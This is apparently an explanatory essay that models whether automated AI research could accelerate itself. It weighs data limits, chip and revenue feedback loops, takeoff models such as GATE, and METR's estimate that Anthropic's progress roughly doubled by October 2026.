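Patel and Han warn that data quality might matter less for larger models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that it does in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models of various sizes on a sample of raw web pages and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw pages if they trained for long enough. Large models also learned something from extra documents whose words were in random order.

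Filtering therefore saves less as compute grows, while the Transformer saves more. This may not matter for some time, because Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered web data will outperform data from one standard filter only in runs of about 10^30 operations, thousands of times larger than today's.

Better filtering can also happen only once for each web page. Patel and Han's data gains came mostly from choosing better parts of the same web crawl, and they stress that this stock is finite.

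### Making data go further

A shortage of data would slow progress less if better algorithms needed less of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Ho and colleagues as evidence that most algorithmic progress has reduced the need for data. But this evidence is weak. In an Epoch AI article, Ho himself says that the uncertainty was very wide and that small changes to the analysis sometimes reversed the result.

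Experiments give better support. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens (pieces of words) of training data and no limit on compute. Repeating the data or enlarging the model eventually made results worse, because the model memorised its training data. They got around this by penalising large parameter values much more strongly and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination.

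*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on the same text four times did almost as well as models trained on fresh text throughout.

Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times as much compute requires twice as much data. A one-off fivefold reduction in the data needed would therefore cover the gap for about two and a half years.

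These methods save data by using more compute, which a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would lack. But such a laboratory would not need ever more text, because its training runs could not process it. During a software intelligence explosion, laboratories are therefore less likely to run out of text in general than of the particular data that would teach models something new.

### Where new data would come from

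AI can produce some of this data. A model can write thousands of mathematics problems with solutions, and a program can discard the wrong solutions. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Companies also build training environments, such as copies of websites or software tools, where a model practises a task and receives a reward when it succeeds.

Another common method, distillation, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97 per cent of the large model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. But someone must first train the large model, so distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't extend them.

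People disagree about how much AI-generated data can help. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the AI publication Transformer, reports the views of several people on each side. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects automated researchers to find algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so such learning is possible. After mastering many digital tasks, such an algorithm might need only a little real-world data to learn physical ones.

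Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that some of the data doesn't exist yet. For instance, much of what chip engineers know has never been written down. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt at training would fail. He thinks such delays would make a takeoff last several more years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, says a shortage of human experts already limits how fast it can make good ones.

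Davidson's example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers could discover how to achieve it in months. A teenager also starts with years of experience of the physical world. Reed's objection is strongest where the information does not exist yet, because no algorithm can learn from a study that nobody has run. It is weaker for skills that people have already recorded in some form, and a learner that needed only a few examples would take up much less of scarce experts' time.

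Automation could speed up data work too. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training data are the kind AI could find by repeatedly changing the data, training a model and comparing the results. Each of these trials would still need chips.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

If data is plentiful for tasks that a program can check and scarce for others, AI may improve quickly at the checkable tasks and slowly at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy.

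Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate in a self-sustaining way even if AI remains poor at most other work. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each algorithmic gain improves them, and on whether that improvement shrinks as algorithms get better.

For example, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20 per cent less time than the last, but adds 30 per cent less to broad capabilities. Algorithmic efficiency then improves at an accelerating rate, while the rate of progress in broad capabilities falls by 12.5 per cent with each doubling (0.7/0.8 = 0.875).

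Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI research involves many of these. Mathematics and much of programming would probably advance at the same time, because their results are also easy to check. Work such as running a company, where success may take years to judge, could lag far behind.

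The split may not be this clear. AI research also depends on skills that are hard to check, such as choosing a promising question, and Reed expects a lack of data on these skills to slow even the narrow loop. But AI that was only good at optimisation might find an algorithm that learns efficiently from experience, and the gains would then spread to other kinds of work.

The speed of takeoff could therefore vary widely between fields. Scores on programming and mathematics tests might rise at an accelerating rate for months or years before progress in medicine or construction accelerated, if it ever did. Even an acceleration confined to software and mathematics could have large effects, since much of the world's infrastructure depends on software.

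## Whether revenue and hardware can widen the next bottleneck

AI companies can add to the chips they own today. Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold each year, or doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a shortage of chips for experiments might not last long.

The hundredfold case looks very different once chips can grow too. Give research labour and experimental compute equal weight, with σ = 0.5, and let compute grow 3.3-fold a year after the jump:

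| Years after the jump | Experimental compute | Research output with 100 times the labour | Research output with the old labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 36 | 53 | 1.9 |

Adding only labour or only chips roughly doubles output, but adding both raises it more than fiftyfold in three years. If chips keep coming at this rate, a compute bottleneck delays most of the gain from AI researchers but doesn't prevent it.

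### What money can buy and what it can't

A company that earns more can order more chips, build more data centres and pay experts to write more training data. These inputs take time to produce, but their supply can keep growing for as long as someone pays. Spending more barely increases the supply of other inputs. Offering more for land beside a power station mostly raises its price, and a town that doesn't want a data centre may refuse permission at any price. Training engineers to run a chip factory takes years.

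The limits on what money can buy can shift. A company that can't get a grid connection may be able to generate its own electricity, and AI might eventually do some of the engineers' work. The limits also depend on who is buying. One laboratory can double its supply of chips by outbidding another, but the industry as a whole can double its supply only if factories make more.

### Two loops that would fizzle alone

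Better AI could also speed up chip research, and better chips would then speed up AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such effects as a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

To see how the network behaves, take two sectors, software and hardware, and write down how much each improvement adds to the rate of discovery:

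| | If software is 1% better | If hardware is 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| New software improvements per year rise by | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| New hardware improvements per year rise by | 0.5% | 0.6% |

These four numbers form a matrix of feedback strengths. If only software improves, each 1 per cent gain raises the number of new improvements by 0.6 per cent. That is less than the technology has grown, so its growth rate falls by 0.4 per cent. Hardware growth would slow in the same way if only hardware improved. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each sector's new improvements rise by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 per cent, and both growth rates increase.

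The figure of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. When a matrix scales a mix of inputs without changing their proportions, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue. Here, the mix is equal gains in software and hardware. In a larger network the mix would be uneven, but growth would still accelerate by itself if the largest eigenvalue were above 1.

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 47 years if only software improves, because each takes 32 per cent longer than the last. They take seven and a half years if hardware improves too, because each doubling then takes 7 per cent less time than the last.

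For two sectors that would each fizzle alone, one can check the condition without computing an eigenvalue. Multiply the two cross-effects, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Then multiply the amounts by which the sectors fall short of sustaining themselves, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The pair accelerates if the first product is larger. Because the cross-effects multiply, a strong link in one direction can't make up for a very weak one in the other:

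| Effect of software on hardware research | Effect of hardware on software research | Largest eigenvalue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | speeds up |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | stays exponential |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | slows down |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | slows down |

Weak feedback between sectors can add up when there are many sectors. If each sector has an effect of 0.6 on itself and 0.2 on each of the others, the eigenvalue is 0.8 with two sectors, 1.0 with three and 1.2 with four. An estimate of r for AI software alone could therefore miss an acceleration driven by feedback among several technologies.

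Feedback between technologies is not new. Chan and colleagues point out that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Chip research has still needed ever more people over the decades this loop has run. The effect of such feedback depends on how strong the links between technologies are, and automation could strengthen them.

### Why a little automation elsewhere could matter

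Davidson and colleagues report that automating research can offset diminishing returns through the technological links between sectors and through an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. They calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years when AI did all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

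It may seem odd that 5 per cent could matter so much. A simplified calculation shows how it might. Suppose the amount of AI research labour is proportional to the efficiency of the software times the performance of the chips, and that AI and people combine with σ = 1. Software and hardware then accelerate together if

(r for software × share automated) + (r for hardware × share automated) > 1

If r is 0.8 for software, software alone cannot produce an explosion, even with full automation. The β of 0.2 for chip density implies an r of 5 if λ = 1. Automating 5 per cent of chip research then adds 0.25, which raises the total to 1.05, just above the threshold of 1. Hardware contributes a lot because, by that measure, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises very slowly.

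This example uses the figure for chips generously, since the figure also covers equipment that AI can't supply. The largest eigenvalue is also only 1.03, so the acceleration would be slow. To reach a singularity in six years, the simulation must have stronger feedback than this example, a faster start, or both.

Complementary inputs could weaken the result further. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn it if tasks are automated fast enough. Tadepalli's model of AI research has a similar condition. This condition is important for hardware, where the remaining tasks include building factories and waiting for finished chips.

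A scarce input can matter even when σ is 1. In the earlier example, the largest eigenvalue for software and hardware was 1.1. If a shortage of specialists and building sites weakened both effects on hardware by a fifth, software's effect on hardware would fall to 0.4 and hardware's effect on itself to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue would then drop to 0.99, and growth in both sectors would slow down instead of accelerating. When the feedback is this close to the threshold, a small shortage in one sector can change the outcome for both.

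### When revenue pays for chips

Even if AI contributed nothing to chip research, it could still earn the money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model of AI research. Progress then accelerates by itself if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1:

- More capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable.
- More capable AI earns more, and the money pays for larger training runs and more data.
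- More capable AI earns more, and the money pays for chips that run experiments and AI researchers, which then find better algorithms.

The second channel doesn't involve any research by AI. A company whose models only answered customers' questions could sustain this feedback loop if each improvement in the models brought in enough revenue to pay for the extra training needed for the next.

Suppose the first channel has a strength of 0.6, so software alone would fizzle. Let β be 0.5 and let capability rise in proportion to both algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Suppose also that 1 per cent more chips for research raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 per cent. The outcome then depends on how much a company's budget grows when its models improve:

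| Budget growth from 1% more capability | Software | Larger training runs | More chips for research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.14 |

The threshold in this example is a budget gain of about 0.22 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no estimate of this gain for AI companies. They cite revenue growth of about threefold a year, but investors have paid for most of the companies' spending. Investors can make the loop run faster than revenue would, since they supply money before the models earn it, but they can also stop funding it at short notice.

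If the budget means the output of the whole economy, the loop looks much weaker so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

The companies also keep only part of the value that their models create. Experiments that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots found that the benefit to users was well above the companies' revenue. Because this surplus goes to users, the companies can't spend it on chips.

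Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and leave them out of their calibration partly for that reason. A laboratory can run a better algorithm on its existing chips almost at once, whereas a new data centre needs money, a site, a power supply and new chips.

The threshold doesn't capture this difference in speed. Suppose each trip round a loop makes AI 20 per cent more capable. Over a year, capability rises about ninefold if each trip takes a month, but only 20 per cent if it takes a year. A takeoff could therefore begin with a burst of software progress, slow as experiments run short of chips, and speed up again when hardware bought with the revenue from that progress arrives.

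### Takeoff models that include the economy

Quantitative modelling of takeoff largely began with a compute-centric model that Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published in 2023. Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and gave even odds that this would take less than three years.

In that model, AI can do more tasks as effective training compute grows, including software and hardware research. The prospect of more capable AI also attracts more investment in chips. Tasks are complements, and the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how much more compute AI needs to do the last tasks than the first.

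Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts similar machinery inside a standard model of economic growth. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, where it links the economy to the atmosphere. GATE links three parts in a circle:

- Investment in chips and research produces effective compute.
- Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and how many digital workers are available to do them.
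- Their work raises output, and part of the output goes back into AI.

GATE includes several bottlenecks. Tasks that AI can't do hold back output, and chips can improve only up to a physical limit. Energy supply and heat from computers can restrict how much computation the world can do. Users can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources.

It also includes an adjustment cost, which is the extra cost per chip of building computing capacity quickly rather than slowly. If this cost rises steeply with speed, spreading construction over more years is more profitable, even when everyone knows that the chips will be valuable.

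GATE's most important omission is data. It also treats algorithmic progress as a single quantity that helps small and large training runs equally, which the work of Gundlach and colleagues contradicts. Its list of tasks is fixed, and technology outside AI doesn't improve. Omitting data and simplifying algorithmic progress probably make takeoff too fast in the model. Holding technology outside AI constant makes growth too slow, especially in the early years.

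GATE also simplifies how investment decisions are made. It calculates what an imaginary planner would do to give people the most consumption over time, and by default the planner knows how AI will develop. A real company invests only if it expects to make a profit, and it may be wrong. Optional settings let users add uncertainty or make the planner ignore some of the benefits of research, and both should reduce investment. GATE is therefore better suited to comparing assumptions than to forecasting dates. In the model, the feedback from output to investment can make growth accelerate, depending on the settings.

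### Chips, power and permission

The supply of computing power has so far kept up with rapidly growing demand. According to estimates reported in the newsletter Import AI, US AI computing capacity grew by more than 200 per cent a year, faster than spending on it, because newer chips do more for the same money. By the same estimates, AI output grew about 24-fold in 2024 and again in 2025 when better algorithms are also counted. Most of that growth came from using chips better, although larger experiments helped companies find many of those improvements.

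According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute per leading model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without a fundamental bottleneck in chip manufacturing or energy. Experts disagree more about later years, mainly over energy and the supply of good data.

Technical feasibility doesn't guarantee that data centres will be built fast enough. The economist Servaas Storm argues that they won't be, because their suppliers will delay them. The makers of copper wire, turbines, transformers and switchgear face shortages of workers and materials, while new sites wait for grid connections and meet resistance from regulators. This is a weak-link argument about construction, because a building full of chips is useless without a transformer. The same applies inside the hardware, where a processor can't run a large model without enough fast memory.

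Storm's list is a good guide to where delays will occur, but not to how long they will last. Higher prices ease many of these constraints after a few years, and capacity has more than tripled annually despite the queues. Constraints that only a public authority or local residents can remove are harder to overcome.

Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 US data centre projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. That is small compared with the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 alone, which was about $725 billion according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A developer can also take a cancelled project to another town. But if opposition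 spreads, the number of willing towns becomes a bottleneck that revenue cannot widen quickly.

Data centres also compete with other users for inputs. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Neil Dutta of the research firm Renaissance Macro that the AI boom could harm other parts of the economy, for instance by making it harder to build houses. Data centres can hire electricians who would otherwise wire houses, so AI can expand much faster than the total supply of electricians, but only while it employs a small enough share of them that it can still draw more from other work.

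### Spending growth meets the size of the economy

The four companies' planned spending for 2026 was 77 per cent higher than their spending in 2025. It equals about 0.6 per cent of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. If spending kept growing at that rate and world output stayed the same, spending would pass a tenth of world output in 2031 and exceed all of it by 2035.

Spending growth must slow before then. Basil Halperin, one of Davidson's co-authors on the network model, calls this problem "running out of GDP". Cunningham and colleagues list his paper on it, subtitled "Straight lines to long timelines", as forthcoming. In their summary, the worry is that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research.

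Some forecasts imply a slowdown. According to an article published by the IMF (2026), data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion of capital spending by 2030. Even if the four companies did all of that spending from 2026 onwards, their spending would have to grow by only about 30 per cent a year. Other companies build data centres too, so the implied growth rate for these four is lower.

However, earlier forecasts of AI spending were too low. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs prediction that US investment in AI might approach 1 per cent of GDP by 2030. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 already exceeds 2 per cent of US GDP, although some of that money goes abroad or to things other than AI.

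Computing power will keep growing after spending stops outpacing the economy, because chips keep improving. Capacity has been rising 3.3-fold a year and spending 1.77-fold, so cheaper and better chips account for about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would double about every 13 months instead of every seven. The slowdown would probably be sharper, because companies have also been moving money from other projects into AI, and they can do that only once.

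AI could postpone this by making the economy grow faster, which is the economic loop in the network model. But the economy would have to grow by 77 per cent a year for spending to stay on its current path without taking a larger share of output. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Even if the economy grew by 10 per cent a year, capacity would still take about a year to double.

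The feedback loop between AI and the economy is therefore unlikely to prevent a slowdown in chip purchases unless explosive growth has already begun by then. A company's own revenue can support chip purchases for longer, because it can grow at the expense of other companies, including those whose workers AI replaces.

### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much such a slowdown would delay AI. They assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute, so extra thinking adds nothing. If compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast, where r here is the return to experimental compute. Effective training compute then grows 1 + r times as fast as physical compute. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute therefore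 halves the growth rate of everything that depends on it, including METR's time horizon.

In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this rule, the slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

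The rule holds only if the time horizon rises by a constant percentage for each 1 per cent of extra training compute. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families that each use the same algorithms throughout, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They consider this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

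The forecast's dates are outdated because it starts from a seven-month doubling time, and time horizons have recently grown faster than that. If AI can do month-long tasks before the slowdown begins, the slowdown won't delay that milestone. The dates could also change if OpenAI revises its spending plans.

The assumption about research labour matters more, because it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let labour contribute as well, with σ = 1. Suppose labour and experimental compute have equal weight, r is 1, and both inputs have been growing equally fast. If compute growth then halves while AI keeps research labour growing as before, progress slows by 38 per cent instead of 50. AI researchers could therefore partly offset a shortage of chips, but the training runs would still grow more slowly. To cancel the slowdown, research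 labour would have to grow two and a half times as fast as before.

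## Measuring whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI companies are adding chips, people and better AI at the same time, so if their progress speeds up, AI may not be the cause. Even if it is, progress might stop accelerating once the supply of chips and people stops growing. The direct test would be to hold chips and people fixed and see whether progress still accelerates, but no company has a commercial reason to try it. Researchers have instead estimated the strength of each link in the feedback loop, or measured how fast one company's models are improving and looked for the cause.

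### Three links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues use the first method. They combine people, experimental compute and AI researchers into a single quantity, research effort. Progress then accelerates by itself if

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

One estimate of r, the returns to research, uses the naive method, which weights each research input by its share of spending. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is r = 1.

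The second number is how much research effort rises when AI gets one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many standard AI tests (benchmarks) into one score. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The third number is how many ECI points algorithms add for a given gain in efficiency. Scores rise by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In the formula this becomes 6.5, the number of points added when efficiency increases by a factor of e (about 2.72, the base of natural logarithms).

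The condition is then 1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, where ε (epsilon) is the second number. Acceleration sustains itself if ε is above about 0.15, which means that a model one point better must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. At that threshold, a 4.5-point improvement roughly doubles research effort. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would therefore bring just enough extra effort for the next, harder doubling to arrive as quickly as the last.

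### Is the loop above the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic staff surveyed for the technical report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

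Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also applies only to labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight and σ = 1, four times as much labour only doubles research effort, and the gain per point drops to about 4 per cent.

The threshold itself is much less certain than either figure, because it depends on r:

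| r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 137-fold |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 2 | 8% | 3.4-fold |

If r is 2, a fourfold rise in research effort over 16 points would have been enough. Rough estimates of r for language models range from 0.4 (for algorithms at a small fixed scale) to 3.3 (for all improvements together). We therefore can't tell from the data which side of the threshold AI research is on.

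An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the first ten points added nothing and the last six produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those six would have added about 25 per cent, well above the threshold at r = 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

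The third number may be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain from better algorithms appears only in larger training runs. If better algorithms added half as many points without extra training compute, the threshold would double to 31 per cent.

### What AI labour's share of spending implies

There is a second way to estimate ε, which avoids asking people how productive they feel. If research effort responds to AI labour in proportion to its cost share, then

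ε = γ × (share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers)

where γ (gamma) measures how many extra copies of the old model one ECI point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from 2023 work on trading training compute against inference compute. A model that is one point better would then do the work of 15 to 30 per cent more copies.

With these values, AI researchers would have to account for at least half of all research spending before ε reached 0.15. At the bottom of the range, even a 100% share would barely be enough. This test is much stricter than the one based on surveys, but γ comes from two older studies of different tasks and models and may be quite different for today's agents.

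Companies don't publish how much they spend on running AI researchers, though OpenAI has come closest. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it was at most 1 per cent six months earlier. The increase is evidence that OpenAI values AI labour much more than it did, but the share could have started so far below 1 per cent that coding agents still use only a small part of its chips.

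In the bottleneck models, AI's share should have fallen if σ were below 1 and its list of tasks were fixed. Its rapid rise suggests that AI is taking on new tasks, as computers did in Jones and Tonetti's account, or that it substitutes well for other inputs. The rise could also be a temporary effect of engineers adopting tools that were already worth paying for.

### How much faster do researchers say they are?

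Estimates of the second link rely heavily on people's own reports. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers put their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic employees have reported larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's most capable internal model in October 2026 said they were on average around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

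Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into answering, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. For example, a programmer may truthfully report writing code 12 times as fast even if that code then waits a week for review.

Counting output doesn't reliably measure the speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the figure measures quantity rather than quality. Studies of other software developers found that much of the extra code never reached users as finished products.

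Tests of particular research skills are more informative. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well models and human researchers decide what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Models have also generally beaten people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

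This uneven pattern fits the apple-picking model, in which AI solves the easier problems first. It also makes a single uplift figure hard to use. An engineer who spends the day on work AI does well may be 12 times as fast, while a colleague tracking down an obscure fault in a training run gets almost no speedup.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This survey would be cheap, and the answers would help to estimate the weights of labour and compute. They would help little in estimating σ, because when an input only doubles, σ affects progress too little for managers to guess the difference.

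### METR's study of Anthropic

Researchers can measure overall speed instead of each link. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on training methods, training compute, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

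The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Taking other evidence into account, most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about the measure itself.

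Lorica reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The drop to 1.4 may mean that Anthropic has accelerated more than its competitors, or that it was progressing unusually slowly before October 2025 and has since been catching up. METR lists a low starting rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

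The result also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in its report on the small model Haiku 5.5, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, points out that someone looking only at released models could still explain the speed-up as a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. That explanation no longer works when the internal models are included.

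Benchmarks can overstate or understate AI progress. AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI training works best. Its rise is therefore good evidence for the kind of narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, but much weaker evidence about AI's ability to run a company or choose a research question. METR also saw signs that AECI had sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data.

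### Was AI the cause?

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Infobae reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, if total progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

Something other than help from AI probably caused the earlier part of the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's account of its interviews with the people responsible, who said they made the advances "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time". METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

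Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted various curves to past results on four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. People can invent methods like this without help from AI, so acceleration alone is poor evidence of a feedback loop.

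METR therefore needed evidence about how Anthropic makes its discoveries. The public can't check this evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the removed material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version.

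Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that saying exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

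METR does not accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR (2026) still disagreed with Anthropic in a May review, which found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's study and Cunningham and colleagues' paper are not entirely independent sources, because Cunningham works at METR, which helped fund the paper.

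### How fast the researchers would have to be

Cotra works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become if AI really has doubled the rate of progress. The calculation uses the same ingredients as the growth models:

- Software is only part of progress. If it used to supply half, and training compute keeps growing as before, software has to advance 3 times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If it used to supply two thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
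- Labour is only part of software research. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight and σ = 1, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the higher speed, Cotra estimates that the necessary increase in labour is about tenfold.

The result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Cotra finds the agreement surprising, and it makes the self-reports somewhat more believable. But both numbers are imprecise enough that they could agree by chance.

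Cotra also stresses that a tenfold increase in this sense is like letting every researcher do ten days of work each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less because of crowding.

The second step assumes that σ is 1. The next table shows how much labour would be needed at other values of σ, again with equal weights for labour and compute. The calculation assumes that experimental compute keeps growing at its old rate, and it does not account for ideas being used up.

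| σ | Software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 0.71 | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.5 | infinite | impossible | impossible |

METR's central estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, because no amount of AI labour could then have made software progress more than twice as fast. A σ of 0.71 or higher would fit the estimate if researchers' true gain were between fivefold and twentyfold. At the low end of METR's range, total progress is only 1.3 times as fast. If software used to supply half of that progress, software progress would have to be 1.6 times as fast, which four times as much labour could achieve even at σ = 0.5.

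METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from the compute used for experiments. If Anthropic has shifted chips towards experiments, or if AI agents waste less of that compute, some of the apparent gain from extra labour would actually come from extra experiments.

### Which bottlenecks does this count against?

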